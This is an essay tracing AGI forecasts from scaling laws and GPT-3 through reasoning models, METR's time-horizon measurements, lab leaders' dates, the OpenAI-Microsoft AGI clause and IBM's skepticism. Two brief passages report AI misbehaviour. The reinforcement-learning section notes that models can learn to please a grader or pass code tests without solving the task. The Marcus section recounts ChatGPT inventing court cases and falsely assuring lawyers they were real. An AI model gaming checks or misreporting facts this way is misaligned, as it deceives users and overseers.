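Language models gave the companies a better argument. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, measured how prediction improves as a model grows. The experiments mostly used transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its error, or "loss", is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so a higher probability means a lower loss.

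If neither data nor training time is holding the model back, the loss depends on the number of parameters *N* like this:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, for which the formula gives a loss of about 2.30. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have the same loss. Ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.076, or 0.84, so the loss falls by 16% to about 1.93, equivalent to a probability of 14%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

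Similar formulas hold for data and computing power. Ten times the data cuts the loss by about 20%, and ten times the computing power, used in the best way, cuts it by about 11%. These gains are small, but they were remarkably regular, and the trend for computing power held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

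A company could therefore estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts how OpenAI did this with GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code. Few earlier forecasts in AI had been so exact or had been tested so far beyond the data they were based on.

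The formulas are only curves fitted to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model and warns against treating it as a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues knew theirs would eventually fail, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their equations began to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

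One of their recommendations failed much sooner. They had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but to increase the training text only 1.8 times. Developers followed the advice, and most of the largest models of the next two years trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They modelled the loss as

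L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The other two terms are the cost of having too small a model and too little data, so enlarging the model eventually achieves almost nothing if the data term stays large.

DeepMind's own Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, had this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored more than seven percentage points higher.

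Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of most of Kaplan's models and partly to a training schedule that did not suit short runs, which made small amounts of data look less useful than they were. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan's team left out part of each model when counting parameters and computing power, an omission that matters most for small models. The correction left the main finding intact, but it meant progress would also depend on finding much more text.

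### From predicting text to general ability

None of these equations predicts what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on being able to add. If a model learns to add, and the probability it assigns to the right digit rises from 1% to nearly 100%, its average loss falls by only about 0.0005, out of a total near 2, which is too little to see on a scaling curve. The loss could also fall a long way because the model had become better at spelling and common phrases.

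Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks, and that smooth progress might hide abrupt changes in ability. The informal argument for expecting general ability was that text describes the world, so a model that predicts text well enough has to capture some of what the text describes. For example, the best way to predict what follows "347 + 285 =" is to add the numbers. But a model might run out of data or capacity before it learned to add, and much of what people know never gets written down.

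Many people came to accept the argument because of GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the OpenAI model, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI trained it only to predict text. To test it on a task, the researchers gave it some examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case, without changing its parameters.

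In this way GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right and almost none of the harder ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit additions in their test and found only 17 of the 2,000, so GPT-3 could not have memorised most of the answers. It also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, as a child might. On analogy questions from an American college entrance exam it scored 65%, compared with 57% for the average applicant. It could remove stray punctuation from inside a word two thirds of the time, a task unlikely to appear in its training text.

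Unlike an expert system, GPT-3 learned arithmetic, translation and analogies from the same training, without anyone planning for them, and larger versions scored higher on most tests. Given the scaling laws, it was reasonable to expect a still larger model to have more skills, but there was no way to tell which ones, or whether they would ever cover everything people do.

Brown and colleagues were more cautious than many of their readers. They reported that GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another. It could not reverse the letters of a word, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Its accuracy fell to about 10% on five-digit sums. Brown and colleagues did not know how far GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples and how far it was recognising tasks it had met in training. They wrote that scaling up pure prediction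 would "likely" hit limits, and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images, all of which developers later added.

By then large companies were starting to pay for work on AGI. OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year with the stated purpose of building AGI. Several OpenAI researchers who had co-written the scaling and GPT-3 papers left to found a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a successor to GPT-3 that it had trained further with human feedback.

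### Promises that failed in the same years

Other forecasts of the period went badly. In February 2011, a year before AlexNet, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two best-known champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each, and buzzed in when its confidence score was high enough. Some AI experts thought the win more extraordinary than Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. IBM promised a commercial medical version, and managers and journalists claimed that it would soon diagnose better than the sharpest doctors, according to INSEAD's (2023) summary of the publicity.

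Watson for Oncology was supposed to recommend cancer treatments after reading more research than any doctor could. In 2017 Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* found that its recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who laboriously told it how to treat particular kinds of patient. Stanford had built MYCIN in a similar way in the 1970s. IBM's executives said the product, after nearly six years of development, was in its infancy but improving fast.

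MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, shelved its own Watson project before it reached ordinary clinical use, after reportedly spending $62 million (BigDATAwire, 2021). Mark Kris, who led the work on Watson at another hospital, is quoted in the same article on one reason for such disappointments. The detail that changes how a doctor treats a patient may not be the main point of the paper it comes from, so finding statistical patterns in the literature could not replace reading it as a doctor does. No version of Watson ever replaced the judgement of cancer specialists. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm. IBM still uses the name in watsonx, a set of tools for companies that want to build their own AI systems.

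Hinton made the best-known forecast about a profession in 2016, when he said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, which would be late 2026. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

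This defence has some merit. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and required 44% less reading work than screening by two radiologists. But most approved programs look for one or a few conditions, often in one kind of scan, while radiologists deal with whatever is in the image, decide which scan to order, and talk to other doctors and to patients. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong because it concerned the whole job.

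Car makers and technology companies were more specific about self-driving cars, so their forecasts are easier to check.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals in ride services, in large numbers, by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
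| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

By the end of 2025, Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in five American metropolitan areas. The technology works, but only where the company has prepared for it, and no car that can drive anywhere a person can is on sale yet. Rare situations, such as a policeman waving the car through a red light or a mattress on the motorway, are harder to handle than ordinary traffic because there are too many for engineers to list or for test drivers to encounter.

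These failures are evidence against assuming, as optimists about language models did, that a system that does very well on a test will soon be able to do the job the test resembles. In all three cases, the job included many situations that the test had left out. The failures don't show that scaling would fail, since none of these people was predicting AGI and Watson used a different technique from GPT-3. Supporters of scaling could also fairly reply that a model with broad knowledge might handle unfamiliar situations better than a system built for one task, and in 2023 they had a much stronger model to support that argument.

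### GPT-4 and the claim that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. About a week later, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They had used an early version of the model for months. They argued that standard benchmarks were a poor way to judge it because the answers might have been in its training text, so they made up new tasks.

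"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) describes tests that Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4. In one, they asked it to write code that would draw a unicorn. When they deleted the horn from the code for one such drawing and asked GPT-4 to put it back, it worked out from the code where the head was and put the horn there. They also asked it to prove, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would not fall. It answered sensibly. Other tests covered programming, mathematics, medicine, law, and stories that required it to keep track of what different characters believed.

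*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* also reported failures. GPT-4 correctly evaluated expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 only 58% of the time, even with single-digit numbers, but it was almost always right when told to write out the steps. The researchers inferred that producing one token at a time left the model with little ability to plan ahead, and thought that fixing this might need a new design.

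Critics mostly attacked the method. Outsiders could not repeat the tests, because the researchers had used a private version of GPT-4 that OpenAI changed before release. OpenAI did not disclose the training text, so nobody could be sure the tasks were new to the model. Many examples were single conversations, so readers could not tell how often GPT-4 would have failed at something similar. The researchers also worked for OpenAI's largest investor. Bubeck and colleagues had themselves called the approach subjective and informal, and said it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation.

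The worry about single examples was serious. Earlier in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman had made small changes to a story about false beliefs that GPT-3.5, a slightly older model, interpreted correctly. In the original, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly said that a character who reads the label will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, the model still said she would expect chocolate. The result shows how little one correct answer establishes, though not that GPT-4 would have made the same mistake. *Sparks* is good evidence that GPT-4 could do an unusually wide range of things, but its single examples are a poor guide to how dependably it did them.

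That October, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, arguing that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI and that people decades from now would recognise them as its first true examples. Earlier systems did one job, while these models could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages, and take on tasks a user described even if their developers had never considered them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented academic references and court cases and made simple mistakes in arithmetic, but pointed out that people have many of the same flaws. They compared the models to ENIAC, an American computer of 1945 that was feeble by later standards but already a general-purpose machine.

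The comparison is weaker than it looks, because ENIAC was general in an exact sense. With enough time and memory, such a machine can carry out any calculation that somebody can program. Nobody has shown anything similar for a language model, whose breadth is judged by testing it on many tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the same chatbots only "Emerging AGI".

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, replied within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), which placed the claim in a tradition of overexcited predictions going back to Minsky. He had already proposed a definition under which AGI must be general and also as resourceful and reliable as a person, and the models of 2023 did not meet it. In June, a New York judge had fined two lawyers who had submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.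 The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and had received a false assurance that they were.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could answer that Marcus had chosen a stricter definition of "AGI". That may fully explain their disagreement over the word, but reliability also limits which tasks a system can do at all. If a model gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will finish a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. A person who makes errors just as often can still do the job by noticing and correcting them, which the models of 2023 were bad at.

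## 2024 to 2025: the case that AGI had become an engineering problem

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering and catches some of its own mistakes. Developers call such systems reasoning models. GPT-4 had also done better at arithmetic when told to write out its steps, but it had learned to write steps mainly by imitating text, while o1 also learned from its own attempts.

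OpenAI published little about its method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own in *DeepSeek-R1*, which it published with a comparable model in January 2025. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In simplified form, one round works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, to a problem with a known answer, such as a competition mathematics question. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
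2. A simple program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the problem is to write code, the program runs the code on test cases.
3. Suppose two of the eight are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right solutions beat the average by 0.75 and the wrong ones fall short of it by 0.25.
4. The training makes every token in the right solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to those differences.

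The training rewards correct final answers and doesn't grade the individual steps. If a model rechecks its work and then reaches the right answer, the training makes such checking more likely. DeepSeek trained one version this way without first showing it any worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

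If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. The model must therefore be able to succeed occasionally from the start. An untrained network would never produce a correct proof, which helps explain why the method became widely used only after companies had trained large models on text.

### A second route to improvement

Until then, scaling had mostly meant larger models and more text, and good text was running short. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that this kind of training would end because there was only one internet. Reinforcement learning eased the shortage because a model can learn from repeated attempts at one problem with a checkable answer, as many as a company will pay for.

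A model could also improve without further training by spending longer on each question. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME problems rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time it spent answering, although each gain required multiplying the computing power. On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, three months after o1 came out.

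The method works only when something can check the answer. In 1957, Simon and Newell used drafting a sick-leave policy as their example of an ill-structured problem, and no program can mark such a policy right or wrong. Developers can have another model grade this kind of work, but the model in training may then learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. Even with code, a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

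It is also unclear how much new ability the training creates. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after it. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given hundreds of tries. In these experiments the training had mostly taught the models to do reliably what they could already do occasionally. That is valuable, because unreliability was the main complaint about the models of 2023, but it gives reason to doubt that more of the same training would add abilities a model lacks altogether.

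### What the laboratory leaders said would arrive

Four months after o1 appeared, Sam Altman wrote in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025) that OpenAI was now confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to Time, OpenAI's traditional definition is the one in its charter. Altman was describing an engineering prospect in the strong sense, in which the method is known and only the work remains.

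Altman did not describe the method or give a date for AGI. His only dated prediction was that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. By the end of that year companies were paying for agents that wrote code, but the prediction is hard to judge because he had not said how much output would have to change. In September 2024 he had written that superintelligence, a system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be "a few thousand days" away, and three thousand days from then would end in December 2032.

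In January 2025, some AI fans took recent teasers from OpenAI employees to mean that the company had already built AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told fans to lower their expectations a hundredfold, two weeks after he published his claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The two statements are consistent, since a company can know how to build something before it has built it, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had that knowledge.

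Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described what he expected in far more detail. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, said that he disliked the term AGI and preferred "powerful AI". He meant a system that would:

- be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels;
- use a computer in every way that a person working remotely can, with more skill than the most capable people;
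- carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification when it needed to;
- control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer;
- run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei thought this could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Because 2026 was only the earliest date, nothing that happened that year could prove the estimate wrong.

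Anthropic's later statements were firmer. In February 2025, after a summit in Paris, it published Amodei's view that powerful AI would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The next month Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and that it would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. In a summary of the document on its website, Anthropic changed "could emerge" to "will emerge" and gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027. The summary attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which did not contain it.

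The target also became easier. In the version for the White House, powerful AI only had to match Nobel Prize winners, and the list of required properties no longer included the millions of fast copies. In January 2026, Amodei returned to his original definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Fortune (2026) reported that he thought such systems might arrive within one to two years. The fairest test of these dates is 2030, because it is the only one that Amodei himself described as a near-certain limit. The website's prediction is due in the spring of 2027.

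Demis Hassabis, now chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave later dates and said more about what was missing. In a January interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he put AGI three to five years away, between January 2028 and January 2030. He defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people. He thought current models lacked adequate reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory, and could not invent hypotheses. He also thought they were too inconsistent, very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. His test was whether a system could invent Go, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. Hardly any person could do either, so Hassabis was comparing machines with the highest human achievements.

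Two months later he told reporters in London that the first forms of AGI would emerge in five to ten years, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. That range, 2030 to 2035, barely overlaps with the one he had given in January. Nothing obvious had gone wrong in between, so the difference suggests that these dates are rough estimates. In May 2026, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible.

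By then the models had become much better at reasoning, the first item on his list, but memory had proved harder to improve. Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning, which means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skills from experience after training, "has not been cracked yet". His engineering claim is the weaker one, and it is more believable because he named the remaining problems and outsiders can check whether they are solved.

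All three men run companies that raise or spend enormous sums on the expectation that AI will keep improving. They base their forecasts partly on results that outsiders have not seen, but they also have an interest in sounding confident, so the argument needed support from an independent measurement.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

In March 2025, METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, in which Kwa, West and colleagues proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. They defined a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it and called the measure a time horizon.

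The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of several files was a script, took a person a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia took about a minute, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another took about an hour. One of the longest, which took about eight hours, was to make a tool for testing financial trades many times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. METR paid people with relevant professional experience to do the tasks and recorded more than 800 attempts. The researchers defined a task's length as the average time of the people who succeeded (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt). When a task had no usable times, they estimated its length.

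Each model then tried the same tasks several times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to the results. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *p* is the chance of success at a task that takes a person a time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is exactly one half, whatever *k* is. So *h* is the 50% time horizon.

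For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, *h* was about 60 minutes, and the curve crossed 80% at about 15 minutes. These two points imply a *k* of about 1. The formula gives a 92% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. The model may finish one in a few minutes or run for much longer than an hour. The figure applies only to tasks like the ones in the test, so it does not mean that the model can do half of everything people do in an hour.

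Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR repeated the measurements in January 2026 with 228 tasks and got a doubling time of about six and a half months for the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and others came out at roughly four months. These are METR's figures for some of the leading models:

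| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from the January table. In March 2026 METR corrected how it fitted the curves, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The correction is small compared with the growth over the period, but it shows that estimates of long horizons depend partly on how the curve is fitted.

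These figures depend on those choices because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but the best models now complete most of the set. When METR first measured Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours. METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust.

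Longer tasks are hard to add because timing ten people on a single month-long task would take ten months of skilled work, and some of them would probably fail.

### Where the trend would lead

A working month is about 167 hours, or about 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours measured in March 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a month in the spring of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it will get there in early 2028. A working year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings from 16 hours. The horizon would reach that in July 2028 at the faster rate and in April 2030 at the slower one.

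These dates are close to the ones Amodei and Hassabis gave. They depend less on the starting point than on the rate. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was 32 hours, every date moves forward by only one doubling time.

The record so far favours the faster rate. Starting from one hour in February 2025, METR's original trend of doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about 3.6 hours by March 2026, and doubling every four months would have produced about 9.5 hours. METR measured at least 16 hours. But this trend, like the scaling laws, is a curve fitted to data, and there is no theory for predicting how long it will last. The growth also came while companies were rapidly increasing their spending on computing power, which they cannot do forever.

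### What the time horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate would be too low for a human employee, but METR used it because the data determine the horizon most precisely at that level. An estimate near 100% would depend on a handful of failures, some of them caused by faults in the tasks. Still, stricter standards give much shorter horizons. On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, about double that of GPT-5, but its 80% horizon was only 2 minutes longer, at 27 minutes.

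Over longer periods, the 80% horizon has also grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated its doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). If both horizons keep growing at about that rate, even a tenfold gap between them would delay any milestone by only about 14 months. The objection is therefore a good reason to add a year or so to the dates, but only weak grounds for rejecting the trend.

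This argument is stronger for work that allows hardly any mistakes. At a 99% success rate, the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of about 36 seconds, although there are too few tasks to test the curve so close to certainty. How much this matters depends on how easily errors can be found and corrected. A programmer can run the tests and tell an agent to try again, but giving a patient the wrong drug may cause harm that cannot be reversed.

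The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR's tasks are mostly about software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Few involve colleagues, changing requirements or opponents. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones, though they were improving on both kinds at similar rates. In July 2025 METR made rougher estimates for other subjects. Horizons in mathematics and science questions were growing about as fast as in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required operating a computer through its screen.

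Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and METR's tasks are of that kind. The time horizon could therefore grow very fast while progress on everything else was much slower, which weakens the argument for AGI in particular.

The human timings may also make the models look more capable than they are. Most of the people METR timed were new to the problem, as a contractor would be. When METR compared contractors with its own staff on real jobs in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 16-hour horizon would equal between 50 minutes and about three hours of work for someone who already knew the code. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from knowledge picked up on the job, and a model without continual learning does not retain such knowledge from one job to the next.

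Even so, the trend was the best evidence in 2025 that AGI was becoming an engineering problem. Most earlier optimists had extrapolated from hardware or a few impressive programs. METR used the same method each time to measure how much work AI systems could do, and the results kept rising. This was strong evidence that AI would soon do long software projects, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the work people do.

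### AGI as a deliverable

Companies were meanwhile planning the data centres and power supply they thought AGI would require. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, and named AGI among its purposes. Anthropic told the White House that by 2027 training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It urged the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by the same year. Plans on this scale show that the companies believed in continued progress, or at least in large profits from it. They are not evidence that the companies were right, since Japan's Fifth Generation project had already shown, on a smaller scale, that heavy investment does not guarantee success.

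An unusual clause in the contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as a deliverable. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licences would not cover. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's access to its most valuable technology by declaring that it had attained AGI, although the term had no agreed definition.

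A later, unpublished agreement between the companies used a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 press report on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI had capped those investors' returns at 100 times what they put in.

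Profits are easier to estimate than general intelligence, but the financial test could be wrong in both directions. A very popular narrow product might pass, while a machine that could do any intellectual work might fail if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The test also left room for argument because it concerned the ability to make the profits, whether or not OpenAI had made them.

The companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. As OpenAI (2025) explained, it could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several terms depended on the panel:

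- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI.

The last of these removed most of the original danger for Microsoft. The company also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI did not say who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply. In February 2026 the two companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

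Two months later they amended the agreement again. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it had been removed. The full contract is not public, but on the published terms, the payments and the licence now end on calendar dates, whether or not anybody has built AGI.

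## 2024 to 2025: the case that something is still missing

In October 2025, the same week that OpenAI and Microsoft announced their plan for an expert panel on AGI, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told an interviewer that the odds of "the current set of known technologies" leading to AGI were 0 to 1%. Nilay Patel of The Verge published the interview that December as *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans in the AI era* (2025).

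Krishna thought the missing ingredient was knowledge. He considered LLMs useful and here to stay, but statistical. He wanted to combine them with the "hard knowledge" that people have spent thousands of years discovering. One version of this idea is neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and logic, though Krishna meant something broader. Even with that combination, he called AGI only a "maybe". He expected the next big idea to come from universities.

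Krishna's estimate covers only the methods known in 2025, not whether AGI will ever arrive. It contradicts Altman's claim that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and neither man published the reasoning behind his confidence. Krishna also told Patel that nobody in 2016 could have predicted today's LLMs, which is a good reason to expect a new technique but also a reason to be wary of 1% estimates in this field.

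It is also unclear what would count as a new technology. LLM agents already look up facts, run programs and use proof-checking software, all of which add something exact to a statistical model. If these tools count as current technology, existing methods already provide some of what Krishna asked for. He may have meant a deeper kind of combination, but he did not describe it well enough for anyone to recognise it.

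Krishna talked about AI often in 2026, but he does not seem to have revised the estimate. In November he said in NDTV's *AI Agents Could Displace About 10% Of Workers In 5 Years* that agents write code "better than most humans". He also thought AI could not do roughly 60% of the world's jobs, such as cooking and driving lorries. Such a machine would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, however well it wrote code.

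### Whether the spending can pay for itself

Krishna also argued that the companies chasing AGI could not earn back what they planned to spend. This is a separate claim, because a method could lead to AGI and still ruin its investors. His arithmetic was simple:

- Filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion.
- Companies had announced about 100 gigawatts, which comes to $8 trillion.
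- They would need about $800 billion of profit a year "just to pay for the interest".

The last figure implies a cost of capital of 10% a year, a rate Krishna did not state or defend. At 5%, the companies would need $400 billion a year. The price per gigawatt is also uncertain. Morgan (2025), in *IBM’s CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, had heard $50 billion, which at 10% would lower the annual figure to $500 billion.

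But interest is only part of the cost. Krishna said the equipment would need replacing after five years. Repaying $8 trillion over five years at 10%, in equal annual instalments, would take about $2.1 trillion a year. Buildings and power lines last much longer than chips, so on his other assumptions the companies would need between $800 billion and $2.1 trillion a year.

Most of the $8 trillion was still only planned. *IBM CEO warns there's 'no way' hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) put the big companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $380 billion for 2025. At that rate, spending $8 trillion would take them 21 years. The same article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that data centres worldwide used about 55 gigawatts, 14% of it for AI. The announced 100 gigawatts would therefore be about 13 times what AI was using. OpenAI alone had agreements worth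 $1.4 trillion, according to Business Today (2025), and Altman was confident of strong returns.

Krishna denied that AI was a bubble. Williams reports in *Trillions in AI spend, "Near Zero" Odds of AGI from Today's Tech* that Krishna thought some shareholders would do well, lenders would never get much of their money back, and the cost of running AI would fall about thirtyfold in five years. That would make AI affordable for far more customers, but companies that had paid 2025 prices would be competing against much cheaper equipment.

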